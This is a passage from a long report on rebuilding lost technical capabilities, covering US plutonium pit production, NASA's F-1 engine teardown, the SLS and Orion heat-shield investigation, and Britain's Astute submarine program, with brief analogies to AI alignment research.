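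NNSA's other projects offer a rough comparison. Y-12 already processes lithium for weapons in a building almost 80 years old, and NNSA wants to move the work to a new one. It first estimated that the new building would cost $871 million to $1.5 billion. By 2025 the expected cost was more than $6 billion and completion had slipped by about six years, which officials blamed on an inadequate early design and mistaken assumptions. Nobody at Y-12 had to recover a lost process, yet the top of the lithium estimate quadrupled, while the estimate for Savannah River roughly doubled. Y-12's uranium plant has also gone billions of dollars over budget, even though Y-12 handles uranium routinely.

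This comparison suggests that NNSA would have badly underestimated the cost of a pit plant even if Rocky Flats had closed only the year before. Lost skill could still be a cause, because the agency and its contractors may be out of practice at building any kind of nuclear plant. But preserving the pit makers' knowledge would not have prevented that loss.

### Whether the country needs the pits yet

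A long gap in production does harm only if someone needs the product before production resumes. Most of the pits in American warheads are now between 37 and 48 years old, and officials worry that radioactive decay will gradually spoil them. The best independent evidence comes from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which concluded in 2006 that most types of pit would last at least 100 years.

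JASON (2019), a short letter, expressed more concern. It complained that NNSA had not given research on aging enough priority over the previous decade and urged the agency to restore pit production "as expeditiously as possible." Supporters of the program have relied on that phrase. Spaulding and Asplund think it could also be read as a rebuke to Los Alamos for neglecting both the research and the production line.

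JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) expresses even less concern. NNSA tried to withhold this summary, dated March 25, but released it in August. Tests before 2010 had found no sign that aging was affecting the properties that matter in a weapon. Some effects have appeared since then, but the scientists judged that the plutonium was aging slowly and that the changes did not cast doubt on present performance. They still recommended restoring production because new pits "may be needed" if aging causes problems later.

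Critics see no reason to rush. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argues that the findings cast doubt on whether the stockpile urgently needs new pits. Coghlan, of Nuclear Watch New Mexico, goes further and says that none of the planned pits are for maintaining existing weapons. The first ones are certainly for a new warhead, the W87-1. Spaulding and Asplund think the United States can keep its land-based missiles without new warheads unless it wants to put more warheads on each missile. They also warn that hurrying endangers workers and will encourage an arms race.

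All these critics oppose new warheads, but their technical point rests on JASON's work, not their own. NNSA says the ability to make pits is critical to maintaining the stockpile. This is easier to defend as a long-term aim than as a reason for haste. If pits last 100 years, the oldest will reach that age around 2078. Two plants together making 80 a year from 2036 could produce about 3,400 by then, roughly the size of the current stockpile. The country could not wait until the 2070s to start production, but on these figures a delay of a few years now would matter little.

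So far, the gap has probably not weakened the existing arsenal, and its clearest effect has been to delay a new warhead. But JASON reached its reassuring judgment without nuclear tests. The group wants experiments with a new underground X-ray machine in Nevada before 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest. As of June 2025, NNSA expected to finish the machine in January 2033, almost three years late. If a serious aging problem appeared before then, Los Alamos would be the only place that could make replacements, and another accident like the one in 2011 could close it.

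## The Saturn V's F-1 engine

The Saturn V, the rocket that carried the Apollo astronauts to the Moon, had five F-1 engines in its first stage. Each burned kerosene and liquid oxygen and produced about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. The last ones flew in 1973. Fogbank and plutonium pits show what a full restart takes, but the F-1 can't, because nobody has built a complete one since the production line closed. It is better evidence of how much newcomers can learn from what an earlier generation left behind. In 2012 a few young NASA engineers took one F-1 apart, and the next January they got part of another running.

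### The story of the lost plans

In 2000, Paul Shawcross of NASA's Office of Inspector General said the Saturn V's blueprints were on microfilm at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and that a federal archive in Georgia held another 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents. He was correcting a popular story that NASA had lost or destroyed the blueprints and could not build the rocket again. Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?* (2017) recounts a version told by some people who believe the Moon landings were faked, in which NASA did this to hide a rocket that never worked. *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans?* quotes Shawcross as saying that the real obstacle to rebuilding the rocket was the hundreds of thousands of parts that nobody made any more.

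The correction is a little too reassuring. The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, whose author had visited the main archives, says they hold hundreds of thousands of pages but have considerable gaps, and that nobody ever had a complete set. Contractors wrote much of the technical documentation and kept it at their own plants. They could throw it away once a contract ended, unless the contract required them to keep it. The companies that built the first and second stages did not even share their documents with each other.

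The F-1 engines are better documented than the rest of the rocket. Rocketdyne, the California company that made them, ran the F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program, which Shawcross dated to the late 1960s. An inventory lists twenty volumes on subjects such as the injector, valves, electrical cables and engine assembly. Rocketdyne also tape-recorded interviews with the people who had designed and made the engine, asking which parts had been hard to produce and what tricks they had learned. The weapons laboratories tried much the same thing in the 1990s, but Rocketdyne started while the work was still fresh in people's minds.

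Rocketdyne, which built the F-1, shrank quickly during the Apollo program. Robert Biggs, a lead engineer on the F-1's development for nine years, recalled in *Remembering the Giants* (Fisher and Rahman, 2009) that the company had 20,000 employees in 1965, 9,000 at the first Moon landing and 2,500 at the last, three and a half years later.

### Why the records were not enough

Workers built each F-1 largely by hand, with thousands of welds, and each engine had small peculiarities that nobody wrote down. The designers had developed parts by repeatedly testing and changing them until they were good enough. The drawings recorded the final design, but often not the reasons for it. Day adds in *Burning thunder* that although the plans survived, NASA and its contractors lost knowledge of the engines as people retired or forgot how to operate them.

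A drawing can specify a tolerance, but deciding to accept a part outside it requires knowing what the engine can withstand. One of the surviving engines has an example in its injector, a metal plate more than a yard across with hundreds of holes that spray fuel and oxygen into the combustion chamber. A worker had started to drill one hole in the wrong place, stopped, and drilled it in the right place instead. Rocketdyne kept the part. Erin Betts, one of the NASA engineers who later took the engine apart, said that a modern manufacturer might throw away parts with such flaws. She and her colleagues wanted to learn which imperfections were harmless.

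Other obstacles had little to do with knowledge. Rocketdyne's suppliers had moved on to other products, and the government and its contractors had long since scrapped the Saturn V's tooling, including the huge frames that held its fuel tanks. *Thunder in a bottle* argues that NASA would not want the old blueprints, because better alloys, welding methods and machine tools have appeared since the 1960s. This is a fair point about building a rocket, but it applies less well to what the engineers had learned about how the engine behaved when it ran.

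### Knowledge gained by blowing up engines

Much of that learning concerned combustion instability, in which the pressure inside the chamber swings violently, sometimes thousands of times a second. When Rocketdyne began work on the F-1, its most powerful engine in production had a tenth of the thrust, and many people expected an engine as large as the F-1 to be unstable.

Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, count 20 unstable runs among the 44 injector tests that Rocketdyne carried out by May 1960. Biggs remembered that the instability occurred in the first few tests, that nobody properly understood it, and that the later demonstration tests all ran smoothly. The team concluded that the design was probably stable. He pointed out that the demonstration tests could only have caught a fault that appeared every time.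 In the first year of testing complete engines, at reduced thrust, about one run in ten became unstable. In the second year, at full thrust, instability occurred eleven times and destroyed three engines.

NASA and Rocketdyne responded in October 1962 with an emergency program called Project First, which accounted for about 2,000 of the 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development. Engineers tried fourteen patterns of injector holes and fifteen arrangements of baffles, short metal walls that divide the injector's face into compartments. To check a design, they set off a small bomb inside the running engine, and the disturbance had to die away within 45 milliseconds. Steve Fisher, a later Rocketdyne engineer, found an old company phone book listing 35 people in a group that worked only on the stability of the main injector.

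Project First's engineers solved the F-1's combustion instability, and all 65 engines that flew worked. But they did not fully learn why the solution worked. R. H. Coates, a senior engineer at Marshall, called the arrangement of the baffles "just a trial and error thing," and nobody knew whether it was the best one. Thirty years after Project First began, Oefelein and Yang still thought that full-scale test data were the most reliable guide for designing such an engine. They compiled the F-1 data partly to preserve that experience.

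The makers of Fogbank also had a process that worked for reasons they did not understand. Unlike them, Rocketdyne's engineers knew the baffles mattered and documented them, so a later team could copy them. A team that wanted to change the baffles, for example to make room for more fuel holes and get more power, would have had much less information to guide them. Livermore's first bomb designers were in a similar position because they had Los Alamos's records but chose a different design.

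Engineers never found a satisfying explanation for some of the engine's other problems. Four times, a vane in the oxygen pump broke and destroyed the engine, always between 107 and 111 seconds after ignition. Two exhaustive investigations found no reason for the timing, and the engineers decided it was a coincidence. They made some changes to reduce wear and limited how long each pump wheel could run. Biggs said that on every flight, people who knew the F-1 noticed when 110 seconds had passed, and then relaxed. A newcomer could read the time limit and the failure reports in a file, but would still have to decide whether the timing was really a coincidence.

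### Taking an engine apart

In 2012 NASA was considering liquid-fueled boosters for the Space Launch System, its planned successor to the Saturn V. NASA's staff knew hydrogen engines well, but the younger engineers had little experience with kerosene engines, and nobody at Marshall had worked on one as large as the F-1. Two young Marshall engineers, Nick Case and Erin Betts, asked to take an F-1 apart to see how it worked. According to the Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*, Case was 27 and had worked at Marshall full-time since graduating in 2008.

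SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes how the engineers began with the drawings, the data packages and an engine that Rocketdyne had assembled in December 1968 and NASA had kept in storage. The special tools needed to open the engine had disappeared, so a contractor scanned the outside by projecting striped light onto it and photographing how the stripes fell. For one awkward bolt, the team used the scan to design an adapter and made it from metal powder in less than half a day. They then scanned each part as they removed it, until they had a computer model of the whole engine. 3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine* says that this took four months for more than 400 major parts, and that NASA needed the model because the blueprints were incomplete. The company sells scanning software, so it has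 a reason to stress the gaps in the paper record.

The team then decided to run one component, the gas generator. This is a small rocket burner whose exhaust drives the pumps that feed the main engine. They took it from a different F-1, which had not flown on Apollo 11 because of a fault in a test and had ended up at the Smithsonian. The metal was in excellent condition, but the seals and gaskets had hardened or rotted. Replacing them took a lot of chemistry, because the plastics industry had changed since the 1960s.

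On January 10, 2013, the gas generator ran for 20 seconds and produced about 31,000 pounds of thrust. By the end of the month the team had fired it eleven times. It is unclear when the project started, but Gradl and Black (2012) had already described the scans at a conference in August 2012, in *Resurrecting the F-1*, so getting from a stored engine to the January firings took at least five months, and probably longer.

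The purpose was partly to train people. In NASA's *World's Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion*, a manager said hands-on work made the staff "smart buyers" of what industry sold them. NASA buys most of its engines, so its engineers need to be able to judge a contractor's work even if they never design an engine. Alignment researchers who direct AI systems may need a similar ability.

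Retired and long-serving Rocketdyne engineers in California and Huntsville, who had designed and tested the original F-1, also advised the newcomers. Nobody seems to have recorded which problems the veterans solved, so we can't know how the newcomers would have managed without them.

### The simplified F-1B

Rocketdyne, by then part of Pratt & Whitney, wanted to sell NASA a new version of the F-1. In April 2012, Rocketdyne and Dynetics, an engineering company in Huntsville, announced that they would offer boosters with two F-1s each, Spaceflight Now reported. That October they won a 30-month contract worth $73.3 million to reduce the risks of the idea. Their engine, the F-1B, was meant to produce up to 1.8 million pounds of thrust, like the F-1A. Rocketdyne had tested the F-1A, an improved version of the original engine, in the 1960s, but it never flew.

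The designers planned to simplify the old engine rather than copy it. They intended to cast or print large pieces instead of welding small ones together, which would have cut the number of parts in the combustion chamber and nozzle from 5,600 to 40. They also dropped two of the most expensive components and replaced the mechanical start-up sequence, in which each step triggered the next, with computer control. The new design would have made some of the lost skill unnecessary, including the welding skill of Rocketdyne's workers in 1968.

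*Update on Risk Reduction Activities for a Liquid Advanced Booster* (Crocker, 2017) gives the fullest account of what the companies achieved. They ran the old gas generator ten more times in February and March 2013. They took an F-1A pump apart and compared it with its drawings, and they cast several new pump parts. In September 2015 they fired a gas generator with a 3D-printed injector, and its performance closely matched the original's.

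The companies had planned to finish with a much harder test, running the gas generator and pumps together, but NASA ran short of money for the program after about two years and gave the F-1B lower priority. By then they had drawn the main parts of the new combustion chamber but had not made them. In early 2014 NASA and the companies had also added work on a different kind of kerosene engine, with about 500,000 pounds of thrust, which might power NASA's boosters and replace the Russian engine on the Atlas V rocket. By that September they were promoting it as the AR-1, according to *Updated F-1 Could Replace RD-180 Rocket Engine* (2014). It was probably easier to justify than the F-1B because it was smaller and had several possible customers instead of one.

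Crocker worked for Dynetics, which had an interest in blaming the budget rather than the engine, but the record contains no sign that the F-1B failed technically. The F-1B also had competitors from the start, including an improved version of the solid-fuel boosters that NASA was already using. The companies' plans in 2013 did not include a test of a complete engine, so even with full funding, the work would not have shown that they could build one.

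### How much came back

A small team, some of them only a few years out of college, learned to dismantle, model and partly run an engine that last flew before they were born. This took them months, whereas Y-12 needed years for Fogbank. They also collected data that the original engineers had been unable to measure. Their success is evidence against the view that a forty-year gap destroys technical understanding.

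But the team had chosen one of the easier parts. The gas generator produces about 2% of the engine's thrust, and NASA picked it partly because it was small enough to test at Marshall. The instability that destroyed engines in the 1960s occurred in the main chamber, which nobody fired in 2013. The team also used original parts, so the test showed that newcomers could understand and operate what Rocketdyne had made, which is easier than making it.

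Besides the drawings and the veterans, they had whole engines to examine and help from colleagues who had spent their careers on other large rocket engines. An object can preserve details that its makers never wrote down, such as the exact shape of a pump blade or the soot from an old test, but not which designs they tried and rejected. Similarly, future alignment researchers could rerun experiments on stored AI models, but they could not learn from the models which results their predecessors had come to distrust.

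The only published estimate for a full restart is from Rocketdyne in 1992, when NASA was studying the F-1A for a return to the Moon. Rocketdyne put the cost of reopening the line at $315 million, about 18% of the cost of developing the F-1. Almost a third of this would have paid for four test engines and a spare. The estimate apparently left out the test stands, and it came from a company that hoped for the order. But Rocketdyne had some grounds for confidence, since it had restarted production of the Delta rocket's engines in 1989 after a gap of 21 years.

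Rocketdyne based the estimate partly on the availability of 248 employees with F-1 experience and 76 retirees willing to come back. *Thunder in a bottle* warned fourteen years later that far fewer were left. Case and Betts opened their engine in 2012, six years after that warning.

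## Building a Moon rocket again: the Space Launch System and Orion's heat shield

The United States launched its last Saturn V in 1973. NASA did not fly another rocket of that class until November 2022, when the Space Launch System (SLS) sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon on Artemis I, the first flight in NASA's campaign to return astronauts there. The young engineers who had fired part of an F-1 engine had built very little of it themselves, but for Artemis, NASA and its contractors had to build a complete rocket and capsule and trust them with astronauts' lives.

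NASA took the main engines and boosters for the SLS from the Space Shuttle, which flew until 2011, instead of trying to rebuild the Saturn V. Many of the rocket's makers were therefore returning to fairly recent work. Orion's heat shield has the clearest link to Apollo, because it revives the material that protected the Apollo crews.

### Schedule and cost

Congress ordered the SLS in 2010 and wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew almost six years after that deadline. The Saturn V had taken about six years to go from approval in January 1962 to its first flight in November 1967.

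NASA expected to have spent more than $55 billion on the SLS, Orion and their ground systems by September 2025, according to its Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). Another audit, quoted by the space journalist Leonard David, put the rocket's share at $23.8 billion. Scott, testifying to Congress for the Inspector General's office, estimated that each of the first four launches would cost at least $4.2 billion, including Orion and the ground systems but excluding $42 billion in development costs. In 2023, senior NASA officials told GAO that the rocket was unaffordable at current cost levels.

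For this money NASA got a rocket that can send 27 metric tons to the Moon, whereas the Saturn V could send more than 40. A larger version, Block 1B, would have raised this to 38 with a new upper stage. But NASA reorganized the Artemis campaign in February 2026, and the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects After Mission Termination* (2026) lists the new stage among four systems that the agency plans to cancel or repurpose. The contracts for these four systems are worth $5.9 billion.

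The second flight, Artemis II, carried four astronauts around the Moon and brought them home on April 10, 2026. NASA had planned to land astronauts on the next flight, Artemis III, but it will now stay in low Earth orbit, where the crew will practice docking with commercial lunar landers. Officials said in October that it was on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). Wall (2026), in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, noted that NASA had not announced a firm date. The agency hopes to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028.

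### Shuttle parts, contracts and Congress

NASA expected to save money by reusing leftover Shuttle engines and steel booster casings. It planned to spend about $7 billion over 14 years on adapting old engines and boosters and making new ones. When auditors checked, the engine contractor had finished adapting only five of 16 engines. An analyst told SpaceRef that refurbishing the engines had turned out no cheaper than designing new ones.

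The auditors found $6 billion in overruns and six years of delay in the engine and booster contracts, according to Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending*. They blamed the inherited designs and cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays a company's costs plus a fee, so the company loses little by running late.

The engines also show that a restart can be expensive even after a short gap. In November 2015, four years after the last Shuttle flight, NASA signed a contract to restart production of the Shuttle's main engine, the RS-25. The NASA Office of Inspector General valued the contract at $3.6 billion through September 2029. In October 2026 NASA was still using a development engine to test parts for the new ones. The price covers many new engines as well as the restart, so it doesn't isolate the cost of relearning. Even so, Rocketdyne's 1992 estimate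 of $315 million for reopening the F-1 line looks optimistic by comparison.

Politics and funding caused much of Block 1B's delay and extra cost. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Space Launch System Block 1B Development* (2024) describes how NASA took money from the new upper stage to finish the first rocket's core stage, while Congress pressed it to finish the upgrade sooner. Work stopped and started, NASA kept changing which mission would use the new stage, and it paid the workforce for seven years longer than planned. Boeing's expected delivery date slipped from February 2021 to April 2027, and the auditors thought the cost of the stage would rise from $962 million to almost $2.8 billion. NASA spent more than $3 billion on Block 1B before setting a formal budget and schedule in December 2023, so for ten years Congress had no agreed baseline against which to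 judge its spending or progress.

The auditors named manufacturing and supply problems among the causes, but most of the causes they listed would have applied even if the builders had never stopped making rockets.

### Bad welds at Michoud

The manufacturing trouble was partly due to a shortage of skill. Boeing builds the SLS core stage at NASA's Michoud Assembly Facility in New Orleans, where Defense Department inspectors monitor the work for NASA. Between September 2021 and September 2023, the inspectors sent Boeing 71 formal requests to correct deficiencies, which they considered a high number for a spacecraft system at that point in its development. In April 2023, the auditors visiting the plant saw a liquid oxygen tank dome that Boeing had set aside because its welds did not meet NASA's specifications. The dome belonged to the third core stage, and The Express Tribune reported that the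 bad welding caused a seven-month delay.

NASA officials blamed inexperienced technicians, poor supervision and poorly planned work orders, the written instructions for each job. The auditors concluded that Boeing had too few trained and experienced aerospace workers, and that the training and work orders it had used to try to compensate were inadequate. This roughly fits what Collins found among laser builders, but because the work orders were poor, the episode doesn't show that good ones would have failed.

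Whatever skill was missing, it was not unique to the Apollo generation. Michoud had made the Saturn V's first stages in the 1960s and the Shuttle's large fuel tanks until about 2010, and Boeing had already built the core stage that flew on Artemis I, so somebody there had known how to make acceptable welds. Technicians at a plant that finishes one rocket every few years probably get too little practice, and the plant may struggle to keep them.

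Management made this worse. Inspectors had been raising concerns about quality at Michoud since 2019, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Transition of the Space Launch System to a Commercial Services Contract*. In 2024 the auditors recommended fining Boeing for failing to meet quality standards, and NASA refused. Seven months is still a small part of the SLS's total delay, since the upper stage alone was running six years late.

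The first launch revealed other gaps in what NASA knew about its own equipment. The exhaust blew the elevator doors off the launch tower. They were fiberglass doors meant to keep out the wind, though officials had believed they were blast doors. NASA had also underestimated the low-frequency sound of the launch. Its own tests had recorded nothing below 20 hertz, so it relied mainly on Shuttle data. Vibrations between 6 and 8 hertz caused the worst damage to the tower's electrical cabinets. Repairs cost more than $26 million, about five times what NASA had set aside. Better records would have corrected the mistake about the doors, but NASA misjudged the sound because it applied good records to a different rocket.

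### Apollo's material on a new capsule

Orion comes back from the Moon at nearly 25,000 miles per hour, about 40% faster than a capsule returning from the International Space Station. The heat shield has to survive temperatures of nearly 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Apollo engineers used Avcoat, a material that chars and gradually wears away during the descent, carrying heat off as it does. NASA chose a modified version for Orion.

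*Orion launch is trial by fire for Apollo-era heat shield* (Sheridan, 2014) described the shield on Orion's first test flight, in December 2014, as "basically the same" as Apollo's. Workers made this kind of shield by filling about 300,000 honeycomb cells with Avcoat one at a time, then curing the Avcoat with heat and machining the shield to shape. The shield worked, though the capsule came back more slowly than it would from the Moon.

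Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion, then changed the method and now makes fewer than 200 Avcoat blocks, machines them to fit and bonds them to the capsule's carbon fiber skin. The company says this takes a quarter of the time and saves money, according to Space.com columnist Leonard David. It also removes much repetitive handwork, just as the designers of the simplified F-1B engine had hoped to remove thousands of welds.

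### What happened on Artemis I

The new shield first returned from the Moon on Artemis I. Engineers had expected the charred layer to wear away smoothly, but it cracked and broke off in fragments. They counted more than 100 places where material had broken off, some more than an inch deep. The cabin stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit, and NASA said a crew would have been safe.

The auditors were more concerned, pointing out that the fragments were large and numerous enough to have damaged a parachute, which could have killed a crew on a later flight. Three of the four bolts connecting the crew capsule to the module behind it had also eroded more than expected. Engineers found an error in the computer model they had used to predict the bolts' behavior.

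### How the engineers found the cause

At first, engineers could make Avcoat lose char in ground tests but could not reproduce exactly what had happened in flight. Senior managers admitted in spring 2024 that they might never find a definite cause.

Engineers cut about 200 samples from the heat shield and found that gas could pass through the Avcoat in some areas. None of these permeable areas had cracked. Amit Kshatriya, the NASA official in charge of the Moon program, said at a briefing covered by The Space Review that permeability was essential, which engineers had realized only when they looked at the undamaged parts.

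The capsule's path explained why gas had built up elsewhere. Orion used a skip entry, in which it dipped into the upper atmosphere to slow down, rose out again, and then made its final descent. This gave it a longer range and a wider choice of landing spots. Avcoat gives off gas as it heats. Between the two dips, the surface heating eased, so char formed more slowly, but heat stored inside the material kept producing gas. Where the Avcoat was impermeable, the pressure rose until the outer layer cracked.

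NASA had tested Avcoat for a skip entry before the flight, but at much higher heating rates than Orion later encountered. At those rates a porous char formed quickly and let the gas out, so the tests didn't reveal the fault. People usually assume that a part that survives harsh conditions will also survive mild ones. AI developers could make the same mistake if they test a model only with extreme attacks and assume that it will behave well in ordinary use.

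To check the explanation, engineers used sensor readings from the flight to work out how much heating the shield had received at each stage. They then improved an arc jet, a machine that blasts samples with extremely hot gas, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California until it could reproduce those conditions. Samples now cracked in ground tests as the shield had in flight. The engineers also heated a single block that was permeable in one part and impermeable in the other, and the result supported their explanation. They ran 121 tests in eight series after the flight, some with lasers at an Air Force laboratory, and used two wind tunnels to test the effects of missing char.

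The Orion investigators had a mechanism, a comparison within one shield, and a laboratory test that reproduced the failure, which is much stronger evidence than investigators usually have about why a restart went wrong. An independent review led by Paul Hill, a former Shuttle flight director, agreed with them. But the work took about two years. According to *NASA Identifies Root Cause of Orion Heat Shield Char Loss*, a NASA official said in October 2024 that the agency knew the cause but declined to say what it was. NASA explained it publicly that December.

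### The decision to fly Artemis II

By then NASA had already built the shield for Artemis II, and its Avcoat was not permeable enough. NASA considered replacing the shield with a newer one, but decided to keep it and bring the capsule in at a steeper angle, so that the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that had trapped the gas.

In May 2024, before NASA made this choice, the auditors warned that a new flight path could make the char loss worse or cause some other failure. The decision stayed controversial until the flight. In January 2026, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, reviewed the findings with outside experts for half a day, then said he had "full confidence" in the shield (Berger, 2026, *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*).

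Engineers found about nine places where the Artemis II shield had lost char, according to Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). NASA also said the shield had behaved consistently with its arc jet tests, so the improved tests matched the flight, as the earlier ones had not. Hill, now speaking for NASA's safety advisory panel, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying." He had endorsed NASA's explanation two years before, so he was not a neutral judge, but the drop from more than 100 sites to about nine does not depend on his opinion.

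The steeper path cut the distance Orion could travel after meeting the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which leaves mission planners fewer places to land if the weather turns bad. From Artemis III onward, NASA will use a more permeable Avcoat, which it hopes will restore most of that range. But Artemis III will return from low Earth orbit, at a much lower speed than a return from the Moon, so under the present plan the new material's first return from the Moon will be with astronauts on board.

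### Lost knowledge or a new design

This resembles the Fogbank case in some respects. In both cases, people revived an old material, changed how they made it, and discovered that its performance depended on a property nobody had controlled. The old product's good record had also encouraged confidence in the new one.

The evidence suggests that the heat shield's problems are better explained by a new design than by lost knowledge. NASA and Lockheed could still make a shield the Apollo way, as they did for the 2014 flight, but they changed the method to save time and money. They also flew the capsule on a full skip entry, which no Apollo crew ever made, so Apollo's engineers would have had no reason to test Avcoat blocks for it.

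Artemis I also had faults unrelated to Apollo or to any loss of knowledge. Devices in Orion's power system that work like circuit breakers opened 24 times without a command. Engineers traced this to radiation, and ground tests had not predicted it. A first flight usually exposes something the designers missed, so a surprise in the heat shield is weak evidence that anyone had lost knowledge.

It is unclear what Apollo's engineers could have added. An engineer with years of Avcoat experience might have asked how gas would escape from a solid block. But in its public explanation, NASA did not compare the permeability of the blocks with that of the old honeycomb, or report testing an Apollo-style shield under the gentler heating of a skip entry. That leaves open whether the honeycomb would have cracked too. If so, experience with the Apollo shield would not have prevented the problem; if not,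 the Apollo method included a safeguard that its makers may or may not have understood.

NASA had identified the permeable areas before the flight, which points to a failure of judgment. Its records already contained the information that later explained the damage, but the engineers did not realize how much the variation mattered and had no test that would have shown them. Fogbank's makers, by contrast, had never measured their impurity.

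### SpaceX and Blue Origin

While NASA was building the SLS, two private companies developed heavy rockets without reviving an Apollo design. SpaceX, founded in 2002, built Falcon Heavy by joining three cores based on its Falcon 9, then began work on Starship, which has about twice the thrust of the Saturn V. Blue Origin, founded in 2000, built New Glenn.

| Rocket | Starting point | First flight | Interval |
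|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | Approval, January 1962 | November 1967 | About 6 years |
| SLS | Law passed, October 2010 | November 2022 | About 12 years |
| Falcon Heavy | Announcement, April 2011 | February 2018 | About 7 years |
| Starship | Announcement, September 2016 | April 2023 | About 6½ years |
| New Glenn | Announcement, September 2016 | January 2025 | About 8 years |

The private companies' times look slightly shorter than they really were, because both companies had done some work before they announced anything. Starship's first flight ended in an explosion after about four minutes, whereas the SLS completed its mission on its first flight.

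The costs are harder to compare. Musk said that Falcon Heavy had cost SpaceX more than $500 million to develop, but this leaves out most of what the company had already spent on Falcon 9. Several years before New Glenn flew, Bezos put its cost at about $2.5 billion. Musk expected to spend around $2 billion on Starship in 2023 alone. These are unaudited figures from the companies' owners. NASA has also paid for part of the later work, awarding SpaceX $2.9 billion in 2021 for a lunar lander based on Starship and Blue Origin $3.4 billion in 2023 for a different lander. Even with generous allowances for what the owners' figures omit, Falcon Heavy and New Glenn cost far less than the $23.8 billion for the SLS.

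Skills from older programs reached SpaceX and Blue Origin through people who had kept working in the industry. Tom Mueller, who led SpaceX's engine work from its first year, had spent about fifteen years at TRW, which built the engine that lowered Apollo astronauts to the Moon. SpaceX's Merlin engine uses the same general type of fuel injector. Rob Meyerson, who ran Blue Origin for most of its first two decades, had been an engineer at NASA. Carrigan similarly found that the important learning in nuclear programs took place in person.

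SpaceX also gave its staff much more practice than NASA's contractors got with the SLS, which has flown twice in the sixteen years since Congress ordered it. The first three launches of SpaceX's small Falcon 1 failed between 2006 and 2008 before the fourth reached orbit. By the time Falcon Heavy flew, the company had launched dozens of Falcon 9s. It flew Starship eleven times between April 2023 and October 2025 and lost several vehicles, and its engineers quickly learned from each loss where they had been wrong.

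NASA could not easily have copied this approach. A company can blow up a relatively cheap, uncrewed prototype, but Congress would probably not accept losing several rockets that cost $2 billion or more each. The tasks also differed, since Falcon Heavy and New Glenn have carried only cargo and neither could send Orion to the Moon as the SLS does. The lunar landers will be a closer comparison because they must keep people alive. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will not choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers until it sees how they perform in tests.

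## Britain's Astute submarines after a gap in design work

When Britain's Ministry of Defence ordered the Astute class of nuclear-powered attack submarines in 1997, the country had not designed a nuclear submarine for almost twenty years. Many of the people who knew how had retired or changed careers. The Astute program is among the best-documented examples of the problems a gap in design work causes. It is also a rare case of a shipyard bringing in another country's designers to help it catch up.

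The fullest account is *Learning from Experience* (2011), by the research organization RAND. The ministry's submarine directorate commissioned it to help the managers of later programs. RAND gained inside knowledge by interviewing many people from the ministry and the shipyard, but some of them may have found it easier to blame the gap in design work than their own decisions.

### What the shipyard lost

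Barrow, a shipyard in northwest England, had built all but three of Britain's first 26 nuclear submarines. The last of these were the Vanguard class, which carries the country's nuclear missiles. The ministry had been planning to build an ambitious attack submarine next, but when the Cold War ended it switched to a cheaper update of an existing class. According to RAND, this effectively delayed the new design by another decade.

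Construction paused for much less time than design. The Barrow yard finished the last Vanguard submarine in 1999 and laid Astute's keel in January 2001. Even so, the yard's workforce fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many were designers and engineers. The yard kept some staff employed by building a tanker and some amphibious ships. These ships were much simpler than submarines, and both they and Astute needed the remaining designers.

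Barrow's old drawings contained little detail, because experienced workers decided for themselves how to build what the drawings showed. For Astute, new design software produced drawings that also specified the steps of construction. These could have made up for some of the missing experience, but the workers were used to the old drawings, and work slowed while they learned to follow the new ones and the designers adapted them to the yard.

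The software raised costs, although the ministry and the contractor had expected it to save labor. Few British designers knew how to use it, and the yard had tried it only on surface ships. Few drawings were ready when construction began. The contract also paid the builder for installing pipes and cables, so workers installed some before the design was complete and later had to tear them out.

The planners had assumed that only four of the submarine's 13 major systems would need a new design, but ten turned out to be new or heavily modified. Many suppliers had left the business, so parts the planners had hoped to reuse from older classes were no longer available.

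There were more problems during testing, which Barrow had not done on a new submarine for about ten years, or on the first of a new class for almost 17. In September 2007 an oil pump failure damaged two of Astute's turbine generators. Staff at the Devonport dockyard, which repairs and refuels the fleet, had some of the experience that Barrow lacked, but they worked for a different company and the builder did not involve them.

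### The customer's loss

Before Astute, the ministry and the Royal Navy employed hundreds of submarine engineers and designers. They drew up the initial design of each class, and about 50 ministry staff checked construction and testing at the Barrow shipyard. In the 1990s the government wanted to spend less on its own staff and believed that private companies would manage the work better. It made the contractor the "design authority," with formal responsibility for the design, and cut its own staff at Barrow to four. Officials assumed that skilled government staff would move to the private sector along with the work, but many had already retired or changed fields.

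The ministry also chose a contractor that had never designed a submarine. GEC-Marconi, a defense electronics company, offered an innovative plan at a lower price than VSEL, which owned the Barrow shipyard. VSEL had allowed for higher costs because suppliers had not made submarine equipment for years. One person RAND interviewed remembered VSEL's proposal as "an expensive and dull design." GEC-Marconi bought the shipyard during the competition, but the two bidding teams had to stay apart until the ministry awarded the contract. When Barrow's staff saw the details of GEC-Marconi's plan, they realized that their new owner had not understood how hard the work would be.

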